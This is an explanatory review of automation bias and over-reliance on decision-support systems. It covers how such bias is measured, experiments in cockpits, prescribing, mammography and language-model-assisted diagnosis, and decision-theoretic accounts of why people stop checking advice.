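# Automation bias and over-reliance on decision-support systems: how early recommendations lead to premature compliance

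## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a computer system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. In an early demonstration in 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues presented pilots in a flight simulator with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised the pilots to shut down the wrong engine, though other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Of the pilots who used this checklist, 75% shut down the engine that was not on fire, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist, as Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026).

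The checklist was a simple decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a decision but leaves a person to make it. Hospital diagnostic programs and chatbots that people consult before choosing are also decision-support systems. People often fail to catch the software's mistakes, even though keeping a person in charge of the final decision should prevent this. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile crews fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and killed three aircrew. The crews acted on the system's automated threat classification, although they had noticed that some of its displays were incorrect. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes harms that range from false legal accusations to death.

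### Commission and omission errors

A commission error is doing something wrong because the system recommended it, such as shutting down the working engine instead of the faulty one. An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out. A pilot on autopilot makes an omission error if the aircraft drifts off its planned altitude and the pilot does nothing because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter clearly shows the drift.

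In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka measured both errors in one experiment. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct readings were on the screen.

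Jovchevski and colleagues hold that an error counts as automation bias only if the person had contradicting evidence available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows the bias if the instruments visibly disagree with it, but has only received bad information if nothing contradicts it. They would also exclude some errors by operators whose workload is so unreasonable that they cannot check.

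The remaining cases can be divided into a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contradicting evidence, and a strong form, in which the person sees it but follows the system anyway. The weak form overlaps with complacency, which is reduced attention to a system that usually works. Counting errors cannot distinguish the two forms because the person makes the same error in both, such as shutting down the wrong engine.

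### Reliance, trust and compliance

Research on AI advisers mostly uses a different pair of terms, over-reliance (accepting the system's advice when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting the advice when it is right). *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) illustrates under-reliance with a doctor who dismisses an accurate AI-generated diagnosis. Both terms describe outcomes, whereas automation bias describes how a person reached a decision. A doctor who studies a wrong recommendation carefully and is persuaded by it has therefore over-relied without showing automation bias. Error rates also miss automation bias when a doctor approves a correct recommendation without reading it.

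Researchers define these terms by correctness because, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) points out, they have no agreed acceptance rate to use as a norm. Part of the reason is that the same acceptance rate can produce very different accuracy. Suppose a system is right two-thirds of the time on a two-option task and a person follows it two-thirds of the time. Accuracy is 100% if the person overrides only wrong advice, but 33% if they override only right advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) works through this case and adds that, as the share of advice followed nears 100%, the joint accuracy of person and system approaches that of the system alone.

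Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help a person reach their goal, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Compliance is the act of following a recommendation. The two can differ widely. The students in Skitka's study put the accuracy of the aid's instructions at about 82%, when it was actually 94%, yet they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. To study the link between trust and compliance, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) asked people to rate their trust after each problem and then observed whether they accepted the AI's advice on the next one.

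Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues (2026) model the same distinction mathematically in *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*. Their system monitors a worker's health and can recommend a break at regular intervals, such as every hour. Trust is a number *T* between 0 and 1 that carries over from one interval to the next. Compliance is either 0 or 1, and the probability that the worker complies with a recommendation is *T*. A worker with trust of 0.7 will therefore refuse three in ten recommended breaks on average, so a single refusal is weak evidence of how much the worker trusts the system.

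"Premature compliance" has two senses, though it is not a settled technical term. In the first, a person follows advice before evaluating it enough to catch an error, as when a pilot reaches for the engine switch before reading the gauges. Compliance can be premature in this sense even when the advice is correct.

The second sense is acting before the action is needed. In the model by Mollabagher and colleagues, every break takes up working time. A worker's trust in the system falls if it recommends a break and the worker's loss of health then stays below the level that matters to that worker. A worker who takes such a break may be right that rest will be necessary but wrong about when. Checking does not protect against this error as it does against the first. For example, a pilot can verify every reading behind a recommendation to divert and still divert an hour too soon.

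### The three-step experiment

If a person's final answer matches the system's, the advice may have changed their mind, or they may have thought so all along. To tell which, researchers have to know what the person would have decided alone. In the standard experiment, participants therefore first judge a case by themselves, for example whether a hotel review is genuine. They then see the system's advice and give a final judgement. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and found that 20 used a sequence of this kind.

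One limitation of this design is that many working systems show their advice immediately, and a person who has already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from one who has not. Another is that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers rather than professionals.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when either the person's first judgement or the advice is right, but not both.

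| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changed to match the advice | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to match the advice | Correct reliance on the system |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Under-reliance |

When the first judgement and the advice agree, the final judgement carries no information about reliance, and those cases drop out.

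Three rates can be calculated from the table. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. The over-reliance rate is the share of cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice in which the person switches. The under-reliance rate is the share of cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice in which the person does not switch. Published figures need careful comparison because their denominators vary. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements, which gives a lower rate for the same behaviour. Ten experiments in their review use an older approach that counts any final answer matching wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already reached that answer alone.

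For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 40 sweets, is advised that it holds 60, and settles on 55. The estimate has moved 15 of a possible 20, so the weight given to the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 that they split the difference, and 1 that they adopted it. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give 1.33 here.) The weight measures how much the advice changed the estimate, but not whether the change made it more accurate. In this example, the person should have moved further if the jar holds 60 sweets, but the advice made the estimate worse if it holds 42.

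### When following is a mistake

People rarely know at the time which advice is wrong, so nobody could meet a standard that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as a mistake. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The lower reference point, called the baseline, is the score from the better of two fixed policies, either always keeping one's own answer or always taking the system's. The upper reference point, called the benchmark, is the best score attainable by choosing between the two answers case by case.

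For example, on a task with two options, a person might be right 70% of the time and the system 80%, with independent errors. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56% | 14% |
| Person wrong | 24% | 6% |

A person who never switches to the system's answer scores 70%, and one who always switches scores 80%. Perfect discrimination, or picking the right answer whenever either party has it, would score 56 + 14 + 24 = 94%. The person and the system disagree in 38% of cases, and the system is right in 63% of those (0.24 out of 0.38). Someone who cannot tell which is right in a given case should therefore follow the system every time. Following it in a random 63% of disagreements, to match how often it is right, lowers accuracy to about 76%.

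A person can beat the system's 80% accuracy only by knowing something about the individual case. If their errors are independent of the system's, they should keep their own answer only when their chance of being right on that case exceeds 80%. Suppose the person gets 90% of cases right on the easy half and 50% on the hard half, while the system gets 80% right on both. Keeping their own answer on easy cases and following the system on hard ones gives 85% accuracy, the best possible for someone who can tell only how hard a case is. This policy still has an over-reliance rate of 36%, because on hard cases the person sometimes abandons a correct answer to follow a wrong recommendation.

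Following the system's advice is therefore a mistake when the evidence available to the person makes the system less likely to be right than they are, provided all errors do equal harm. In the 70/80 example, a person without further clues should refuse the advice if wrongly following it would do more than about 1.7 times as much harm as wrongly refusing it (0.24 divided by 0.14). Shutting down a working engine while another burns could easily exceed that ratio. The example also assumes, for simplicity, that the person and the system err independently. If the system is instead right on every case the person gets right, and on some others too, the person is wrong whenever the two disagree and gains nothing by refusing the advice.

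A high over-reliance rate can thus accompany better decisions. The person who always switches has an over-reliance rate of 100% and scores ten points more than the person who never switches, whose rate is zero. Similarly, Skitka's students with the aid obeyed most of its wrong instructions, yet they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. The older scoring method adds another problem. Under it, someone who never looked at the advice would have an over-reliance rate of 30%, because they would share 6 of the system's 20 errors by chance.

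Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this excess reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an older experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, nearly every group of participants would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer, and even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly from also considering the human judgement.

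The AI models in those experiments were weak by current standards, and with a stronger system the over-reliance rate overstates the harm even more. If the system's accuracy in the example rises from 80% to 95% while the person's stays at 70%, always following the system gives 95% accuracy, and perfect discrimination would add only 3.5 points instead of 14. The over-reliance rate of a person who always follows the system is 100% in both cases.

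## How often people follow wrong advice

In several experiments, researchers planted errors in a system's recommendations, and people followed more than half of the wrong recommendations even though the evidence against them was easy to find. These rates are not estimates for ordinary work, because most of the experimental systems were wrong far more often than a working system is likely to be, and some experiments did not measure how often people make the same mistakes without a system. Correct advice also helped people in the same experiments, sometimes more than wrong advice hurt them.

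### Cockpit experiments

In a flight experiment with 80 students, published in 1999 by Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students with a computer aid followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They also missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without the aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called the experiment the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid.

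Nearly all the aided students contributed to that 65%. Of the 39 in the analysis, 38 followed at least one of the six wrong instructions, 59% followed at least four, and 23% followed all six.

Skitka gives no control rate for commission errors because the unaided group received no instructions to follow, but one can be inferred from the averages. Unaided students responded correctly to 83.68 of the 100 events. These included 71.85 of the 88 events on which the aid worked properly, so the other 11.83 correct responses came from the 12 on which it failed. Unaided students therefore made almost no mistakes on the six events with wrong instructions, and nearly all of the 65% commission error rate is due to the aid.

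The 3% baseline for omission errors is somewhat flattering. Any button press counted as noticing an event, even a press of the wrong button. On the 88 other events, where only the right button counted, unaided students failed 18% of the time. But Skitka scored both groups' misses in the same way, so this does not explain the gap between them. (The report's abstract gives the aided students 65% accuracy on the six critical events, but the average number of misses works out at 59%.)

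On average, aided students responded correctly to about 11 more events than unaided students when the aid was right, and to about 6 fewer when it was wrong. If students' reactions to right and wrong prompts didn't change with the error rate, the aid would become a handicap once it was wrong more than about 20% of the time, compared with 12% in the experiment. The real threshold may be higher, because students would probably grow warier of an aid that failed more often.

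A second experiment in the same report tested whether having a co-pilot would help. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. All had the aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average they missed 1.85 of the unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions (54%). Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either error, perhaps partly because the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either. Students whose training explained the two errors followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

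Professional pilots did no better in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the warning display showed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

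Those flights included no comparison with unaided pilots, who also sometimes shut down engines wrongly. In Mosier's 1992 experiment, 75% of pilots with an automated checklist made this error, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist, so the automated checklist accounts for only about 50 percentage points of its users' error rate.

### Prescriptions and mammograms

By the early 2010s, researchers had found similar errors well beyond aviation. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed 74 papers from several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and concluded that the bias "appears to be a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields". *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* quotes this conclusion in a discussion of government decisions. Most of the research in the 2011 review showed better overall performance with decision support,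 but Goddard and colleagues complained that researchers often overlooked the new errors that came with it.

Goddard also ran an experiment with general practitioners, using twenty prescribing scenarios, for the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012). Some of the doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, and the effect was statistically significant. Harder cases did not make them more likely to switch.

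The most useful comparisons come from a later experiment on prescribing, in which the same people worked with correct alerts, wrong alerts and no alerts. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 Australian medical students nine simulated patients and a list of drugs to prescribe for each. Every list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The software correctly flagged this drug for three patients. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. For the remaining three there were no alerts, and the students knew this. Throughout the experiment, the students had a drug reference that could settle any doubt.

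| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs without the software (first column), so its failure to alert them accounts for about 29 points of the 77.8%. False alarms had a larger effect, raising by about 57 points the share of cases in which students withheld a safe drug. Correct alerts reduced missed errors by 41 points, or 83% of the unaided rate. (The paper's summary gives these differences in per cent, but they are percentage points.) The 8.3% of errors that students still missed despite a correct alert are cases of under-reliance.

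If prescribing a dangerous drug and leaving out a safe one did equal harm, these students would do better without alerts only if wrong alerts occurred in more than about a third of cases. The harms are unlikely to be equal, though. One of the nine dangerous prescriptions was potentially lethal and five were serious, while the harm of leaving out a safe drug depends on how badly the patient needs it.

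Two features of the design probably raised the error rates. The students were novices, and only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing. They were also told that the alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong, when the software failed in half of the cases in which it was switched on. This gave them reason to trust it too much, although they were instructed to always check the drug reference.

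Experienced radiologists are also vulnerable. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

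| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit from right ones, because both columns come from readings with a suggestion on the screen. For example, if these readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly by themselves, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. The table also does not show how often readers followed wrong suggestions, since some readers would have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway.

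The table shows that readers added little to this system's accuracy, even though the system was poor. A reader who always accepted the suggestion would have rated 70% of the last 40 mammograms correctly. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would get about 62% of them right and very experienced readers about 71%. Part of the reason is that, even when the suggestion was correct, readers in all three groups gave a wrong rating to nearly one mammogram in five.

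In a smaller study in the same review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

That is a loss of 32 points when the system gave no prompt. The loss was 38 points for Skitka's students and 29 for the medical students. The tasks and participants differ so much that the similarity may be a coincidence, but all three comparisons suggest that an incomplete system can make people miss things they would otherwise have seen.

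### Physicians and language models

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis with a fluent argument for it. In a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

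In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

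These averages understate the effect because they include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the physicians given flawed recommendations named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the other three cases. In that case, at most 38% of the planted errors led to a wrong first choice, well below the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. One likely reason is that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The physicians also had more than twelve minutes per case on average.

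Because every physician in the trial had access to a model, the results cannot show whether half-wrong advice is worse than no advice. An earlier trial in Pakistan, run from December 2024 to May 2025, included a group without a model. The 58 physicians who completed it had also received training in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that those with a model scored 71.4% and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%.

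That 42.6% can't be compared directly with the 73.3% that physicians scored with flawed recommendations, because physicians with unaltered advice scored 71.4% in one trial and 84.9% in the other. The difference therefore doesn't show that half-wrong advice is far better than none.

Trials differ in how much a language model helps physicians. In an American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The Pakistani physicians gained far more but still scored 11.5 points below the model alone. Training or their lower starting point may explain the difference. Physicians in both trials made too little use of the model's accuracy, the opposite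 of the over-reliance that trials with planted errors measure.

Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. The half who also saw a rating of how far they could rely on each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

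The gain suggests that physicians without the rating were accepting errors they could have avoided, although the rating may also have made physicians more willing to accept correct advice. Qazi and colleagues did not include a group that received error-free recommendations or one that worked without the model, so the full effect of the errors is unknown.

Another experiment, with 223 healthcare professionals, did compare performance with a baseline. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and wrong support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that correct support increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. The figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot grow tenfold. For someone who is right half the time, raising the odds tenfold,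 from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1, would increase accuracy to 91%.

### Whether expertise protects people

The mammography experiment is the clearest evidence that expertise helps. When the system's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. They were also slightly more accurate when it was right, so they were not simply more sceptical of every suggestion. Even so, they misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often.

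Inexperienced people can also gain more from a good system. In a 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions markedly reduced the gains. Keeping such tools from junior doctors would therefore protect them from wrong advice but also forfeit much of the benefit.

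In aviation, by contrast, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, and experience did not stop the pilots on the simulated Los Angeles flights from shutting down an engine. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* offers a partial explanation. Experience can make people more confident in their own decisions and so less reliant on a system, but growing familiarity with the technology can also lead them to doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information.

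The tasks differ as well. A radiologist has to look at the mammogram to rate it, and can apply expert knowledge to what it shows. A pilot who trusts an alerting system may never look at the gauge that would reveal a fault, even if he or she knows how to read it. Expertise may therefore protect people better against a wrong suggestion about evidence in front of them than against a system's failure to alert them. No experiment described here has tested this directly.

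General knowledge of AI is a different kind of expertise, and the 2025 trial shows that physicians who have it can still follow wrong advice. All 44 physicians had taken the course, however, so the trial does not show whether they would have done worse without it.

### From planted errors to working systems

Researchers plant errors at a high rate because rare errors would take too long to study. If a system were wrong in one case in 100, most participants in a 40-case experiment would see no errors.

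| Experiment | Cases in which the system was wrong | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, 80 students | 12% | With and without the aid |
| Lyell and colleagues, 120 medical students | 50% of cases with alerts switched on | Correct alerts, wrong alerts and none |
| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | Right and wrong suggestions |
| Physicians in Pakistan, 2025 | 50%, for the group with planted errors | Unaltered and flawed recommendations |

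Sánchez notes that the advice in the mammography experiment was wrong far more often than advice from systems in clinical use. Frequent errors inflate the number of mistakes people make in an experiment, but they also give people a reason to be careful, which may make them less likely to follow any single piece of wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier work in which people caught fewer failures when the automation was highly accurate.

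Estimating the harm from a system in use requires both its error rate and the share of its errors that people follow. If a system is wrong in 12% of cases and people follow 65% of its errors, it will cause 7.8 mistakes per 100 cases. If its error rate then falls to 2%, but people come to trust it so much that they follow 90% of its errors, it will cause 1.8. The total harm falls by about three-quarters, even though people are more likely to follow each error.

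The MASAI trial tested AI support under working conditions in Swedish breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do.

Between screening rounds, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were found with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The rate with AI support should have been higher if radiologists had been missing many cancers because the AI did not flag them. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% without AI support to 80.5% with it. These results are compatible with the sharp fall among the NHS readers, because that figure covers only cases in which the AI had missed a cancer. Readers can do worse on those cases and still find more cancers overall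 if the AI misses few and points out many that they would have overlooked.

However, a system can be widely used and still be inaccurate. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Its alerts were wrong more often than the advice from most of the systems in the experiments. The researchers did not measure how often clinicians followed the false alerts or took the lack of an alert to mean that a patient did not have sepsis.

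It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to machines. In another study that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as either the output of an AI system or the opinion of a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. At least some of what researchers record as automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice when unsure. If so, replacing the software with a fallible colleague might not prevent the errors.

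Field incidents are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows what the same people would have decided without the system. The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 knew that some of their displays were incorrect, but that alone was not evidence that the system was wrong about those aircraft. The causes of the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, are even less certain. Press reports citing US officials, including Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* in November 2026, attribute the strike to over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir, whose Maven targeting system US forces used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26.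 By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, the operators showed automation bias only if they had evidence against that target, such as the reported warnings, and relied on the system instead.

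## Why people stop checking

Researchers offer four main explanations for why people follow a decision-support system without checking it. Users may be paying attention to other tasks. They may want to save the effort of checking because the system is usually right. Seeing the suggested answer first may shift their judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Or they may feel that the system shares responsibility for the result and leave part of the work to it, as people do when working in groups.

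The explanations lead to different predictions. If limited attention is the cause, people should make more errors when they have more to do. If they are saving effort, they should check more when mistakes have worse consequences for them. Anchoring should affect even people who evaluate the case carefully, and a sense of shared responsibility should weaken when people know they will answer for the outcome themselves. More than one explanation can be true, and few experiments isolate any of them.

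### Attention: Parasuraman and Manzey's model

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias come from the same process, in which attention moves away from the evidence.

1. A person is more or less ready to leave the system unwatched. This "complacency potential" depends on the person's attitude to technology and on how reliable and consistent the system has been.
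2. The situation determines how far this readiness affects behaviour. Someone who is tired or has several tasks is more likely to turn their attention elsewhere.
3. The person then gathers less of the raw evidence, such as gauge readings, or looks at it without taking it in.
4. Nothing bad happens while the system is right. When it fails, the person makes an omission or commission error.
5. The outcome affects the next case. An uneventful case makes the person readier to skip a check, while a failure that the person notices reduces trust and restores some vigilance.

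The correction in the fifth step is weakest for the people who most need it, because those who don't check notice fewer failures. A doctor who never opens the drug reference may never learn that an alert was wrong. Warnings can also wear off if people encounter no errors. In the formal model of *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a person's estimate of an assistant's reliability starts from the stated error rate and rises with every correct answer.

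At the third step, people may look at information without taking it in, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". Lyell and colleagues cite two experiments by Manzey and others, from 2010 and 2012, in which some people followed wrong advice even though they had looked at all the information needed to show it was wrong. In the strong form of automation bias, a person sees contradicting evidence but follows the system anyway. This may include both people who understand that a gauge contradicts the system but trust the system more, and people who read the gauge without noticing the contradiction. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from a record of which screens people opened.

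However, Lyell and colleagues also report that people who check more of the evidence make fewer commission errors, so these errors do not usually come from looking at the evidence without taking it in.

The evidence on workload is mixed. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, medical students followed most of the wrong alerts even though they had only one task to do. The prevailing view, according to the paper, has been that automation bias occurs only when people handle several tasks at once. Neither more complex cases nor interruptions made the bias worse. With faulty software, students missed the dangerous drug in 79% of simple cases, 79% of cases with an interruption and 75% of complex ones.

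Neither test was severe. The complex cases contained 17 pieces of information instead of six, but students without alerts missed 48% of the dangerous drugs in complex cases and 46% in simple ones, so the extra information may not have made the task much harder. The interruption was a dose calculation, and half-finished prescriptions stayed on the screen so students could see where they had stopped. The experiment therefore shows that people can neglect the evidence even without competing tasks, but it doesn't show that a heavy workload is harmless.

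### When checking is worth the effort

A person who stops checking may be making a sensible trade. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from following wrong advice and *c* the cost of checking. Suppose that a check reveals 60% of errors and an error costs 100 units. If the advice is wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units. If it is wrong 1% of the time, a check is worth 0.6. A person for whom checking costs 1 unit should therefore check the first system and not the second.

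This person misses every error the second system makes, but only 1% of all cases end in an error. When the person checked the worse system and missed 40% of its mistakes, 2% of cases did.

Checks can be brief or thorough, so people usually have to decide how long to spend on them. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed in the 1940s, to people checking AI drafts. The longer someone looks without finding an error, the less likely it is that one remains. They should stop when they expect another minute of looking to save less than a minute of later trouble.

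In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with one that gets through takes 600. Finding an error therefore saves 590 minutes. The best time to stop checking is when the chance that the draft contains an undetected error falls to 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. For an error rate of *p*, the best checking time is 5 × ln(*p* ÷ 0.0085) minutes, or zero if *p* is below 0.85%. The table applies this formula to five error rates.

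| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors that get through | Finished drafts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 17% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 0.5% |

As the system improves from 10% to 1%, a sensible person saves time but does not produce better work, since the last column stays the same. Meanwhile the share of errors that get through rises from 8% to 85%. A researcher who measured only how often people miss a system's errors would see what looks like severe and growing complacency in someone making the best possible choice. (The last column is exactly constant only if the chance of finding an error follows the curve that Lijo assumes.)

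*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) finds that advice can make the final decision worse if it arrives before people gather costly information of their own. This can happen even when people are rational. Suppose an error costs $100, and a person working alone is right 50% of the time by guessing and 90% of the time after research that takes $10 worth of effort. The research prevents an average of $40 in errors, so the person does it. Now suppose free advice is right 85% of the time, and research would raise this to 93%. The research would now prevent an average of only $8 in errors, so the person skips it. Accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, but the person saves $10 of effort and loses an average of only $5 to extra errors.

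This assumes that people know the error rate. By Lijo's calculation, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. By the same method, 20 clean drafts in a row rule out only error rates above about 14%. People who stop checking after a few good weeks may be acting on too little evidence, even if the system turns out to be reliable.

In Lijo's example, overestimating a system's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. A person who thinks a system with a 10% error rate is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are dealt with. Someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses 7 minutes. Lijo tested the model's predictions on AI reviewers rather than people.

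Checks also show how reliable the system is, a benefit the formula leaves out. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, suggests that as errors become rare, checks do less to catch them and more to keep trust calibrated. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when the single case would not justify it.

### Who bears the loss

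The formula also covers shared responsibility. As Lijo notes, someone else often bears the loss when an error gets through. A person who expects to bear only a fifth of the loss has an *L* of 20 instead of 100. At an error rate of 5%, a check is then worth 0.6 units to that person instead of 3, the same as if the error rate had fallen to 1%.

This overlap makes the two explanations hard to separate, because people who are held accountable also have more to lose from errors. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people made fewer commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy, a result that either explanation would predict.

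Skitka's finding that co-pilots did not reduce errors is also ambiguous. If two people each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The pairs did no better than students working alone, perhaps because each student left the gauges to the other, or because both relied on the same aid.

### What saved effort does not explain

Looking without seeing is the hardest behaviour for the rational account to explain, because the person has already done most of the work of checking. A defender could reply that opening a screen takes little effort and thinking about its contents takes much more, so people do less of the thinking. That may be true, but it makes the account difficult to refute, since almost any missed error could be explained as the result of saving effort.

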